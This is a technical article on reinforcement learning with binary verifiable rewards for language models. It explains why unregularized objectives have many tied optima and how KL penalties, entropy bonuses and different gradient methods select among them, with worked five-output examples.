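# Non-uniqueness of the optimum in unregularized reinforcement learning with binary rewards

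## The training setup and the terms needed

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a system by scoring the results of its actions and making high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The score is called the reward. Developers of large language models now routinely use reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming, where a computer program can check the answers. This variant is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In its simplest form the reward is binary, with 1 for an answer that passes the check and 0 for one that fails. Training is "unregularized" when the objective contains only that reward, with no term that keeps the model near its starting point.

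Such an objective usually has many optima. A model that always gives the same correct solution earns the full reward, and so does a model that samples from thousands of correct solutions. The objective alone therefore doesn't determine which optimum training reaches.

### From a prompt to a reward

A round of training starts with a prompt, such as a competition math problem. The model writes an output, which includes both its reasoning and its final answer. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from the probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. A program called the verifier then marks the output 1 (accepted) or 0 (rejected), and an update changes the model's parameters to make accepted outputs more likely.

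The verifier may check very little of the text. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, uses about 17,000 mathematics problems whose answers are all integers. When a problem's original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the developers had a language model rewrite the question to ask for a + b + c, which a program can parse without mistakes. The verifier then only compares two integers. The reasoning before the integer can take any form, so a single prompt can have an enormous number of accepted outputs.

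For a given prompt, the policy π is the probability distribution over outputs that the model gives, and the base model is the model from which reinforcement learning starts. The accepted set contains every output to the prompt that the verifier marks 1. The total probability that the policy puts on this set is the success rate:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{y \,\in\, \text{accepted set}} \pi(y)$$

Because the reward is 1 on the accepted set and 0 elsewhere, J is also the expected reward. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, write the RLVR objective as exactly this sum, averaged over prompts. They also define the quantity on which the sum places no constraint, the split among accepted outputs:

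$$q(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{J(\pi)} \quad \text{for accepted } y$$

Suppose a policy puts probability 0.3 on one accepted output, 0.1 on another and the rest on rejected ones. Then J is 0.4, and q splits 75 to 25 between the two accepted outputs. If training doubles both probabilities, J rises to 0.8 without changing q. If training instead moves the 0.1 to the first output, J stays at 0.4 but the split becomes 100 to 0.

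*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses an example with five possible outputs, of which the verifier accepts the first three. The base model gives the five outputs probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, so its success rate is 0.50 and its split among the accepted outputs is 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. The table compares the base model with three policies that always pass.

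| Policy | y₁ (accepted) | y₂ (accepted) | y₃ (accepted) | y₄ (rejected) | y₅ (rejected) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Filtered model | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Uniform-correct policy | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Point-mass policy on y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The filtered model is the base model with the rejected outputs removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1, so the accepted outputs keep their relative probabilities. The uniform-correct policy gives every accepted output the same probability. A point-mass policy always gives the same output, here the one of the three that is least likely under the base model.

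### The policy gradient and the baseline

The basic update moves the model's parameters θ a small step in the direction that raises J fastest. That direction is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\,\big]$$

The update samples outputs from the current policy and, for each accepted output (R = 1), moves the parameters towards making that output more probable. A rejected output (R = 0) adds nothing to the sum and loses probability only because the probabilities must total 1. The reward is the weight on each output's term in the sum, so every accepted output has the same weight.

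A language model has too many possible outputs to compute this average exactly, so training estimates it from a small number of samples, and the estimate is noisy. To reduce the noise, the algorithm subtracts a reference value b, called the baseline, from the reward before using it as a weight. The difference R − b is called the advantage. With b = 0.5, an accepted output has weight +0.5 and a rejected one −0.5, so the update now directly lowers the probability of rejected outputs.

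Subtracting b leaves the average update unchanged, provided b does not depend on the output being scored. The average of ∇ log π under the policy is the gradient of the total probability. The total probability is always 1, so this gradient is zero, and multiplying it by b still gives zero. The choice of baseline does affect how widely individual updates scatter around their average.

### GRPO, worked through for eight outputs

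The dominant algorithm in this field is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) obtains the baseline from a second neural network, typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of outputs to the same prompt and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. The group had 64 outputs in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DAPO*. With eight outputs, three of them accepted, a step goes like this:

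1. The model writes eight outputs and the verifier returns three 1s and five 0s.
2. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375.
3. The standard deviation of the rewards is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484.
4. Each output's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}$$

5. An accepted output therefore gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77.
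6. Every token inherits the advantage of the output it belongs to. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the three accepted outputs and lowers that of the tokens in the other five.

When GRPO uses the same batch for several updates in a row, it multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. It clips this ratio, commonly to between 0.8 and 1.2, to keep one batch from changing the model too much.

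All three accepted outputs get +1.29, whatever they contain. If all eight pass, the mean is 1, every advantage is zero, and the group produces no update. *DAPO* treats this as wasted computation, so it discards groups in which every output passes or every output fails, and keeps sampling until the batch holds only mixed groups. Once a model passes every time, the reward therefore stops changing it, whichever optimum it has reached.

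*DAPO*'s verifier gives rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The advantages are the same either way, because they are computed by subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the division by the standard deviation in its variant, Dr. GRPO, because it gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves. Dr. GRPO also removes a division by output length. When one output in eight is accepted, that output's advantage is 2.65 with the division by the standard deviation and 0.875 without it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that removing this division gives less weight to hard prompts with few successes, which are arguably the most instructive.

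### The KL penalty

GRPO as first published had one more term. The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a policy π and a base model a it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, a) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{a(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when π and a agree everywhere, and it grows as π puts weight on outputs that a rarely gives. In the five-output example, using natural logarithms, the divergence from the base model is 0.69 for the filtered model, 0.75 for the uniform-correct policy, and 2.30 for the point mass on y₁.

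A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the expected reward, so training maximises J(π) − β KL(π‖a). The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. At that value the filtered model scores 0.972, the uniform-correct policy 0.970 and the point mass 0.908. Without the penalty all three score 1. A tie-breaker is any term or procedure that ranks policies with equal success rates, and the KL penalty is a tie-breaker for every β above zero.

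People wanted the penalty for a purpose other than breaking ties. RLVR took it from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from a reward model, a neural network trained to predict human preferences. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. As Liu and colleagues explain, the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model can be trusted.

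### Why so many recipes leave it out

*DAPO* drops the penalty. It argues that human-feedback training aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from the original, whereas a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting distribution anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty isn't needed to keep a reward model within the range where it is reliable, because the verifier is a rule that compares two integers and works equally well on unfamiliar text. Setting β to zero also saves the memory and computation that a second copy of the model would need, and they add that it may improve performance.

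This argument correctly rules out the danger that the reward becomes wrong far from the base model, but it doesn't address how the policy splits probability among outputs that the verifier rightly accepts. A binary reward gives all of these outputs the same score, so even an accurate reward doesn't determine the split.

Some experiments also supported dropping the penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate DeepSeek's reasoning model, reports that the Open-Reasoner-Zero project found the penalty unnecessary in large-scale training and found that it limited the growth of response length. When the Skywork-OR1 project tested the penalty on a 7-billion-parameter model, it pulled the policy back until its divergence from the reference model was close to zero, and scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, stopped improving. However, Light-R1 and Logic-RL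 kept the penalty and also reported substantial gains, so it does not necessarily prevent learning.

Other 2025 papers drop the term for practical reasons. *Sharing is Caring* (2025), whose verifier gives rewards of 1 or 0, set the term's weight to zero after initial experiments showed that training was more efficient without it. *AgentMath* (2025) omits the term to encourage exploration. In December, *Olmo 3* (2025) described removing it as "a common practice" and reported that this allows freer updates and had not led to instability or over-optimisation.

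How common is it in 2026? A systematic count does not seem to exist. The nearest thing is a software default: in TRL, a widely used training library, the GRPO trainer sets β to 0.0 unless the user changes it, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* likewise calls leaving the term out common practice. Individual papers fit that description:

- *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) and *DeepTool* (2026) both list a coefficient of zero, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the term from its objective.
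- *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops it for want of memory: the policy and a reference model together did not fit on the two processors available.
- *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) sets it to zero on the ground that the penalty can do harm where the reward is exact.
- *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) does the same well outside mathematics, in training a model to write reports on CT scans.
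- *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five training runs, on tasks from software engineering to reading charts, with neither a KL term nor an entropy term (a bonus for spreading probability widely).

These examples are not a random sample, and exceptions are easy to find. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) trains with a binary reward, groups of eight and β = 0.01. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps a coefficient of 0.04 in its GRPO baseline because, without it, training on sparse rewards collapsed and the error rose. But that penalty measures distance from the policy that generated the latest samples, so it slows each step without tying the model to a fixed starting point. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) still cites 0.04 as a common value. Theoretical papers also tend to keep the term. For example, *Beyond Normalization* (Kim, Kim and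 colleagues, 2026) includes the KL penalty in its definition of RLVR. "RLVR" therefore covers two objectives, and only the one without the penalty leaves the optimal policies tied.

A recipe with β = 0 can still have a reward that is not purely binary. *DAPO* penalizes outputs longer than 16,384 tokens, and among the five Nemotron runs, one has length terms and another penalizes long turns. These terms rank accepted outputs against each other, but only by length or number of turns. Two correct 3,000-token solutions that use entirely different methods still earn the same reward.

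In the five-output example, training without a tie-breaker starts from a success rate of 0.50 and can reach 1. It might end at the filtered model, the uniform-correct policy, a point mass on any of the three accepted outputs, or some mixture of these. Which of these policies does training reach, and why?

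## Why every policy that always passes the verifier is optimal

We cannot answer that question from the objective alone, because all these end points maximise it. The proof takes a few lines and holds for any verifier and any number of outputs.

### The proof

The probabilities of all outputs sum to 1, so the success rate is 1 minus whatever the policy puts on rejected outputs:

$$J(\pi) = 1 - \sum_{y \,\in\, \text{rejected}} \pi(y)$$

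Probabilities can't be negative, so J can't exceed 1, and it equals 1 exactly when every rejected output has probability zero. This condition doesn't restrict how the policy divides its probability among the accepted outputs, so every distribution over the accepted set is optimal, and no other policy is.

In the five-output example, the filtered model scores 0.20 + 0.44 + 0.36 = 1. The uniform-correct policy scores 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1. A point mass on y₂, the accepted output the base model favours most, scores 0 + 1 + 0 = 1.

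J is also linear in the policy. If a coin flip decides which of two policies generates the output, the overall success rate is the average of their success rates. Mixing two optimal policies in any proportion therefore gives another optimal policy, so two accepted outputs are enough to produce infinitely many optimal policies.

The set of all distributions over N outputs is called the probability simplex. It is a triangle for three outputs and a tetrahedron for four, with a point mass at each corner. The optimal policies form the face of the simplex whose corners are the point masses on accepted outputs. With m accepted outputs, this face has dimension m − 1, because the m probabilities can vary as long as they sum to 1. In the example, the face is a triangle on the boundary of a four-dimensional simplex. When training uses many prompts, the policy can divide probability among accepted outputs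 differently for each prompt, so the dimension of the optimal set is the sum of the faces' dimensions across prompts.

Several papers contain a version of this argument. Theorem 4.1 of Lochab and colleagues states that every policy on the accepted set is a stationary point of the objective (a point where the gradient gives no direction of improvement), and their proof establishes the stronger result that each of these policies is a global maximum. They conclude that the optimisation dynamics alone determine which one training reaches. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) gets the same result from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the standard test for an optimum under constraints. For this problem, the conditions require every output with positive probability to earn the same reward and no other output to earn more, and any distribution over accepted outputs satisfies them.

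*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* adds that an optimum at a corner of the set puts all its probability on a single output, and it presents this result under the heading of mode collapse (the concentration of a policy on one or a few outputs). The result is true, but it gives no reason to expect training to end at a corner, because points in the middle of the face are just as optimal.

With binary rewards, a collapsed policy has the same expected return as a spread-out one with the same success rate. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the expected-return objective itself, but the objective doesn't favour collapse in this case. If maximising expected return does push a policy towards one output, the push must come from the optimisation procedure.

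### Other training objectives have the same ties

GRPO does not climb J exactly, since it divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Could that break the ties? *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) works out what several common algorithms maximise, and for each one finds a function of the success rate alone, averaged over prompts:

| Algorithm | What it maximises for each prompt |
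|---|---|
| REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient with reward 1 or 0 | J |
| Rejection sampling: keep the accepted outputs and fine-tune on them | close to log J |
| GRPO | close to arcsin √J |

All three functions increase with J, so they reach their maximum at J = 1 and have the same set of optimal policies. They differ in the weight they give to progress on one prompt relative to another. The slope of arcsin √J is 1/(2√(J(1 − J))), which is large when J is near 0 or 1. This is the extra weight on almost-never-solved and almost-always-solved prompts that Liu and colleagues removed in Dr. GRPO. The choice of function affects which prompts a model of limited capacity will master. But on a single prompt, two policies with equal J get equal scores, however each divides its probability among responses.

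### When there is only one optimum

The face is a single point if the verifier accepts exactly one output. The optimum is also unique when the reward is graded and a single output earns the highest grade. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ earned 0.8, 1 and 0.9 instead of 1 each, only the point mass on y₂ would be optimal. If they earned 0.8, 1 and 1, the tie would leave a smaller face, consisting of every mixture of y₂ and y₃.

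Dymetman notes a third possibility, that no optimum exists because no output attains the supremum of the reward. Suppose an output of n tokens earned a reward of 1 − 1/n and outputs could be of any length. Every policy would then have a lower expected reward than some policy that produces longer outputs.

If maximising expected reward has a unique solution, that solution is a point mass. If an optimal policy gives positive probability to two or more outputs, they must all earn the maximum reward, since otherwise moving probability to the better ones would raise the average. But then a point mass on any one of them is also optimal, so the original policy isn't the only optimum. So no reward function that scores outputs one at a time can make a diverse policy the only optimum. Doing that requires a term that depends on the policy's own probabilities, such as the KL penalty.

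### Why the set is so large for a language model

A mathematics problem with one right answer still has more than one accepted output, because the output is the whole transcript and the verifier checks only the integer at the end.

Suppose a correct solution has 20 places where the model could write either of two interchangeable words, such as "so" or "hence". These choices alone give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 accepted outputs, and therefore a face of optimal policies of dimension 1,048,575. Other methods, orders of steps, and detours that still reach the right integer add more. To accept only one output, a verifier would have to compare the complete text with a single permitted string.

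Most of these differences, such as differences in wording, are unimportant. In part of their analysis, Lochab and colleagues therefore let each "output" stand for a cluster of solutions that follow the same strategy. The proof also works for clusters, because J only adds up probabilities. So even if we ignore wording, a problem with five workable strategies has a four-dimensional set of optimal ways to divide probability among them.

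A language model computes its probabilities with a softmax, which never returns exactly zero, so every rejected text keeps some small probability. Real models therefore have success rates below 1 and only approach the face. The objective still doesn't determine a unique policy, because policies tie at every success rate. The success rate J and the split q can be set independently, and the objective depends only on J. For example, if we multiply any q by 0.99 and spread the remaining 0.01 over rejected outputs, the resulting policy has J = 0.99.

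J and q can vary independently only if the model can represent every combination of them. A model with limited capacity may be able to reach a high success rate only with certain choices of q, as in Dymetman's experiment with a small model that cannot represent the filtered model.

### What the objective predicts

If training works, we can predict from the objective that the success rate will be near 1 and that nearly all outputs will have any property shared by every accepted output, such as ending in the right integer. For any other measurable property of the text, an optimal policy's average can lie anywhere between the lowest and highest values among accepted outputs.

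Optimal policies can differ widely in average output length. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ are 200, 900 and 4,000 tokens long, the average output is 1,876 tokens under the filtered model, 1,700 under the uniform-correct policy and 900 under the point mass on y₂. For every value from 200 to 4,000, some optimal policy has that average length, so knowing only that the model was trained to optimality does not narrow the range.

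How a policy splits probability among accepted outputs can also affect its success if conditions change. Lochab and colleagues consider a shift in which an adversary chooses some accepted outputs to stop working. If the adversary disables one of the three accepted outputs in the example, the uniform-correct policy still succeeds with probability 2/3. The filtered model succeeds with probability 0.56, because the adversary removes y₂, and the point mass on y₂ always fails. They prove in Theorem 5.1 that the uniform-correct policy is the unique best choice under this criterion. This is a good reason to want a uniform split, but the criterion is their addition and isn't part of the ordinary training objective.

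### A small penalty and no penalty

With a KL penalty, training maximises J(π) − β KL(π‖a), where a is the base model. For every β above zero there is exactly one best policy, and it has a simple formula. Write J₀ for the base model's success rate, 0.50 in the example. Then the optimum is

$$p_\beta(y) = \frac{a(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z_\beta}, \qquad Z_\beta = (1 - J_0) + J_0\,e^{1/\beta}$$

In words: multiply the base probability of each accepted output by e^(1/β), leave the rejected ones alone, and rescale. To prove that this is the optimum, take the logarithm of π(y)/p_β(y) and average it under π. Rearranging gives

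$$J(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|a) = \beta \log Z_\beta - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|p_\beta)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only at π = p_β.

Every accepted output gets the same multiplier, so the accepted outputs keep their base-model proportions. Their relative shares at the optimum are 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 at every β. Changing β only affects how much probability stays on rejected outputs, which also depends on the base model's success rate. Dymetman calculates that a target success rate of 0.9 needs β = 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time, and β = 0.45 if it succeeds half the time.

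An entropy bonus works in much the same way. Entropy, H(π) = −∑ π(y) log π(y), measures how widely a policy spreads its probability, and the bonus adds τH(π) to the expected reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the link between the two terms as a lemma:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|a) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log a(y)$$

If a is the uniform distribution over all outputs, the last sum is a constant. An entropy bonus is therefore a KL penalty whose reference is the uniform distribution instead of the base model. With this penalty, the optimal policy is proportional to e^(R(y)/τ), so it gives all accepted outputs equal probability.

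For the running example, the two optima compare as follows.

| β or τ | Success rate with KL penalty | Split with KL penalty | Success rate with entropy bonus | Split with entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 | 0.803 | 1/3 each |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 | 0.917 | 1/3 each |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 | 0.99997 | 1/3 each |
| Limit as it shrinks to 0 | 1 | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 | 1 | 1/3 each |
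| Exactly 0 | 1 | any | 1 | any |

Shrinking the KL penalty towards zero leads to the filtered model, while shrinking the entropy bonus leads to the uniform-correct policy. Setting either coefficient to exactly zero leaves the same objective, J, with all its ties. The choice of penalty or bonus therefore determines which of J's optima the limit reaches. One could get any split that gives every accepted output some probability as the limit by measuring KL from a reference model that has that split.

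*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from this formula that the regularised optimum gives every action nonzero probability and so cannot collapse. That is true only in the narrow sense that no action's probability falls to zero. If the base model's split were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the optimum under a KL penalty would have the same lopsided split.

### The filtered model as the nearest optimum

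Dymetman's Proposition 2.3 explains why the KL limit lands where it does: of all the policies that always pass, the filtered model is the one closest to the base model. Call the filtered model f. On the accepted set, a(y) = J₀ f(y), so for any policy π that always passes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|a) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{J_0\,f(y)} = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|f) + \log\frac{1}{J_0}$$

The constant log(1/J₀) comes from excluding the rejected outputs and is the same for every perfect policy. The remaining term is zero for the filtered model and positive for every other policy.

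In the example, the constant is log 2 = 0.693 nats (a nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural), and the filtered model's divergence equals this constant. The divergence is 0.745 nats for the uniform-correct policy and 1.514 nats for the point mass on y₂.

At β = 0.01 the three policies score 0.9931, 0.9925 and 0.9849. The filtered model beats the point mass by only 0.008.

So a small penalty is a weak tie-breaker, and a success-rate advantage of one percentage point would outweigh it here. Dymetman shows the same effect with two imperfect policies. The first passes 93% of the time and splits its passing probability among the answers as the filtered model does. The second passes 98% of the time but puts 0.88 of its probability on y₃. Their KL divergences are about 0.44 and 1.22 nats, so the second policy scores higher when β is below roughly 0.064. At 0.04, the value in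 *DeepSeekMath*, it scores 0.931 and the first scores 0.912. The filtered model would beat both, but the model class or the training run may not be able to reach it.

In Theorem 3.1, Dymetman shows how p_β approaches the filtered model as β shrinks. The theorem has four parts, and he credits the first two to *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), an earlier paper he co-authored.

1. Each output's probability converges. For an accepted output it is a(y)/(J₀ + (1 − J₀)e^(−1/β)), which tends to a(y)/J₀. For a rejected output it is a(y)/Z_β, which tends to zero because Z_β grows without limit.
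2. The total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, tends to zero. The filtered model puts nothing on rejected outputs, so this distance is just the probability that p_β still puts there, (1 − J₀)/Z_β.
3. The forward divergence KL(f‖p_β) tends to zero. The ratio f(y)/p_β(y) is the same for every accepted output, so the divergence is the logarithm of that ratio, log(1 + ((1 − J₀)/J₀)e^(−1/β)).
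4. The reverse divergence KL(p_β‖f) is infinite for every β above zero.

At β = 0.1 in the example, the total variation distance and the forward divergence are both about 0.000045, but the reverse divergence is infinite, as the last part states. Reverse KL averages log(p_β(y)/f(y)) over outputs drawn from p_β. On a rejected output, p_β(y) is small but positive and f(y) is zero, so the logarithm is infinite. Since p_β gives that output positive probability, the average is infinite too.

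KL(π‖f) is also infinite for every policy π with full support, meaning one that gives every output some probability, as a softmax language model always does. Developers therefore can't train such a model by minimising KL(π‖f), because every candidate would have the same infinite score. They can use the forward divergence KL(f‖π), which stays finite, and *Whatever Remains Must Be True* builds a training method around the filtered model f as an explicit target.

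The filtered model is also the unique optimum of another objective, without taking a limit. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the logarithm of the verifier's score as the reward, so an accepted output gets 0 and a rejected one gets minus infinity, and they keep a KL penalty of fixed strength. No finite reduction in the KL penalty can make up for a rejected output, so the optimum is the policy with the smallest penalty among those that always pass, which is the filtered model. In the same appendix, they describe the filtered model as "one of the optimal solutions (not unique)" for the ordinary 0–1 reward without a penalty.

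Dymetman warns that a recipe with β = 0 won't necessarily end near the filtered model, even though recipes with tiny β have it as their optimum. The filtered model beats any fixed competitor at every sufficiently small positive β, but its lead shrinks to zero as β does. It therefore comes out ahead only if the policies are compared before β goes to zero, because at β = 0 there is no difference between them.

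### Two meanings of "uniform"

A language model writes one token at a time, so it can spread probability evenly over whole outputs or over the choices at each step. Suppose y₁ begins with the word "Let", and y₂ and y₃ both begin with "First". A policy that is uniform over accepted outputs begins with "Let" one time in three. A policy that chooses evenly at each step among the tokens that can still lead to an accepted output begins with "Let" half the time, and gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Both policies always pass the verifier, so both are optimal for J.

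A vanishing bonus on the entropy of the whole output selects the policy with 1/3 each. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies this limit in general multi-step problems. Even when the regularised optimum converges as the coefficient shrinks, its limit generally differs from the policy that is uniform over the optimal actions at each step. To reach that uniform policy, the paper uses two temperatures, one for computing action values and one for choosing actions. Adding a small entropy bonus therefore doesn't fully specify the split either.

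### A correction to a published theorem

With a Shannon entropy bonus, the optimum keeps some probability on rejected outputs for every τ above zero. Lochab and colleagues are therefore wrong to claim, in their Theorem 5.2, that the uniform-correct policy is the unique optimum for every τ between 0 and some threshold τ₀. That policy puts exactly zero probability on rejected outputs.

With m accepted and n rejected outputs, the optimal policy, which is proportional to e^(R(y)/τ), scores τ log(m e^(1/τ) + n). The uniform-correct policy scores 1 + τ log m, which equals τ log(m e^(1/τ)), so it scores lower whenever n is at least 1. In the running example at τ = 0.5, the optimal policy gives probability of about 0.306 to each accepted output and 0.041 to each rejected one. It scores 1.592, compared with 1.549 for the uniform-correct policy.

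The mistake is in the first step of the published proof. That step takes a policy with probability ε on rejected outputs and moves that probability to an accepted one, which raises the expected reward by ε. The proof assumes that entropy falls by at most a constant times ε, so a small enough τ makes the move worthwhile. No such constant exists, because an output with probability p contributes −p log p to the entropy, and the slope of this function, −log p − 1, grows without limit as p approaches zero.

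If we start from the uniform-correct policy with τ = 0.1 and shift a little probability from an accepted output to a rejected one, each unit shifted lowers expected reward by 1 and raises the entropy term by 0.1 × log(1/(3p)), where p is the rejected output's current probability. The gain exceeds the loss as long as p is below about 0.000015, so the first small shift always increases the regularized objective.

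This property of Shannon entropy was known well before RLVR. *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that if a regulariser's slope becomes infinite at zero probability, the optimal policy gives every action a nonzero probability. The paper names Shannon entropy as an example.

Theorem 5.2 would be correct for a different regulariser. *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization* (2017) uses a version of Tsallis entropy, a quadratic measure of spread whose slope at zero is finite. The paper gives a condition for which actions keep positive probability. Under that condition, if the reward is binary and m outputs are accepted, all rejected outputs have probability zero when the coefficient is at most m. In the example, any coefficient up to 3 makes the uniform-correct policy the exact optimum.

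Part of Theorem 5.2 also holds with Shannon entropy. The split is exactly uniform at every τ, and the whole policy tends to the uniform-correct policy as τ goes to zero. The error also does not affect the training method that Lochab and colleagues propose, because the method's penalty acts only on the split q and gives no incentive to keep rejected outputs.

The correction matters more for a language model than in the five-output example, where the leftover probability is tiny at small τ. The odds of a rejected output under the optimum are (n/m)e^(−1/τ), where n/m is the number of rejected token sequences for each accepted one. This ratio is enormous for a language model because nearly all token sequences are gibberish. If one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is acceptable, the optimal policy passes more than half the time only when τ is below about 0.0004, and at τ = 0.01 it would write almost nothing but rejected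 text. A KL penalty replaces n/m with the base model's own odds of failure, (1 − J₀)/J₀, which is 999 for a base model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts. For that model, any β below about 0.14 gives a success rate above one half.

Lochab and colleagues decide against a global entropy bonus, but they attribute the difficulty to optimisation dynamics. They argue that because the bonus acts on all outputs, it can raise the probability of incorrect ones and hinder convergence to the uniform-correct policy. They also find its results sensitive to the coefficient. The formula e^(R(y)/τ) implies that even perfect optimisation would not fully remove the problem, because the optimum keeps some probability on rejected outputs.

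## Which optimum exact gradient ascent reaches

A vanishing penalty or bonus selects one optimum, but without either, the optimum reached depends on the training procedure. This dependence is easiest to follow in a simplified setting with two assumptions. First, the update uses the exact gradient, as if the verifier had been run on every possible output, so there is no sampling noise. Second, every output has its own adjustable score, so raising the probability of one solution affects the others only because probabilities must sum to 1. Researchers call this the tabular case because the policy is then a table with one entry per output.

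The optimum that exact gradient ascent reaches depends on how the length of a step is measured, because the gradient is the direction in which J rises fastest for a step of a given length. There are several reasonable ways to measure length. Natural gradient, projected gradient and softmax gradient ascent each measure it differently, and they end at three different optima from the same base model and with the same objective.

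In the five-output example, the base model gives the three accepted outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and each of the two rejected outputs 0.25. The figures below come from solving each rule's equations for this example, not from a published paper. Unless stated otherwise, the steps are infinitely small, so the policy changes smoothly over training time t.

### Natural gradient keeps the proportions

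Natural gradient measures a step by how much it changes the distribution, in the sense of KL divergence. In the tabular case it gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(y) = R(y) - J$$

The log-probability of an accepted output rises at rate 1 − J, and that of a rejected output falls at rate J. All accepted outputs have the same rate, so the ratios between their probabilities don't change, and their split stays at 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. The odds of success, J/(1 − J), grow by a factor of e per unit of time. They start at 1 and reach 9 (a success rate of 90%) at t = 2.2 and 99 at t = 4.6. Because the odds grow without bound while the split stays fixed, the policy converges to the filtered model.

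The size of the steps makes no difference to the split. A step of size η multiplies the probability of every accepted output by e^η and then rescales, so after steps that add up to t the policy is

$$\pi_t(y) = \frac{a(y)\,e^{tR(y)}}{(1-J_0) + J_0\,e^{t}}$$

This is the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, with 1/t in place of β. Stopping natural gradient ascent at t = 25 gives exactly the same policy as full optimisation with β = 0.04, even though the training objective contained no penalty.

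Müller and Cayci (2024) prove in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that the correspondence also holds for problems with many successive decisions. Under natural gradient, the policy at every time t is the unique optimum of the reward minus 1/t times a divergence from the starting policy. When several policies are optimal, natural gradient converges to the one with the smallest divergence from the starting policy. For a single decision with a binary reward, that policy is the filtered model.

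Dymetman's warning about recipes with β = 0 doesn't apply to exact natural gradient ascent, because running it longer has the same effect as shrinking β.

### Projected gradient adds equal amounts

One can also treat the probabilities themselves as the parameters and measure steps by Euclidean distance. J is the sum of the accepted probabilities, so its gradient is 1 for each accepted output and 0 for each rejected one. To keep the probabilities summing to 1, the update rule subtracts the average of these five values, 0.6, from each of them. Each accepted output then gains probability at rate 0.4, and each rejected output loses it at rate 0.6.

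The rejected outputs reach zero at t = 0.25/0.6 ≈ 0.42, and the motion stops there. By then each accepted output has gained 0.167, so the limit is (0.267, 0.387, 0.347). If the rejected outputs had started with unequal probabilities, some would have reached zero before others. The rule would then have moved the policy back to the nearest valid distribution after each step, and the accepted outputs would still have gained equally. With m accepted outputs the limit is always

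$$\pi_\infty(y) = a(y) + \frac{1-J_0}{m}$$

This policy is the nearest to the base model in straight-line distance among all policies that always pass, while the filtered model is the nearest in KL divergence. Müller and Cayci have a similar general theorem for other distance measures, but it assumes that the motion continues forever. Here the motion reaches the boundary of the simplex in finite time, so the direct calculation is needed.

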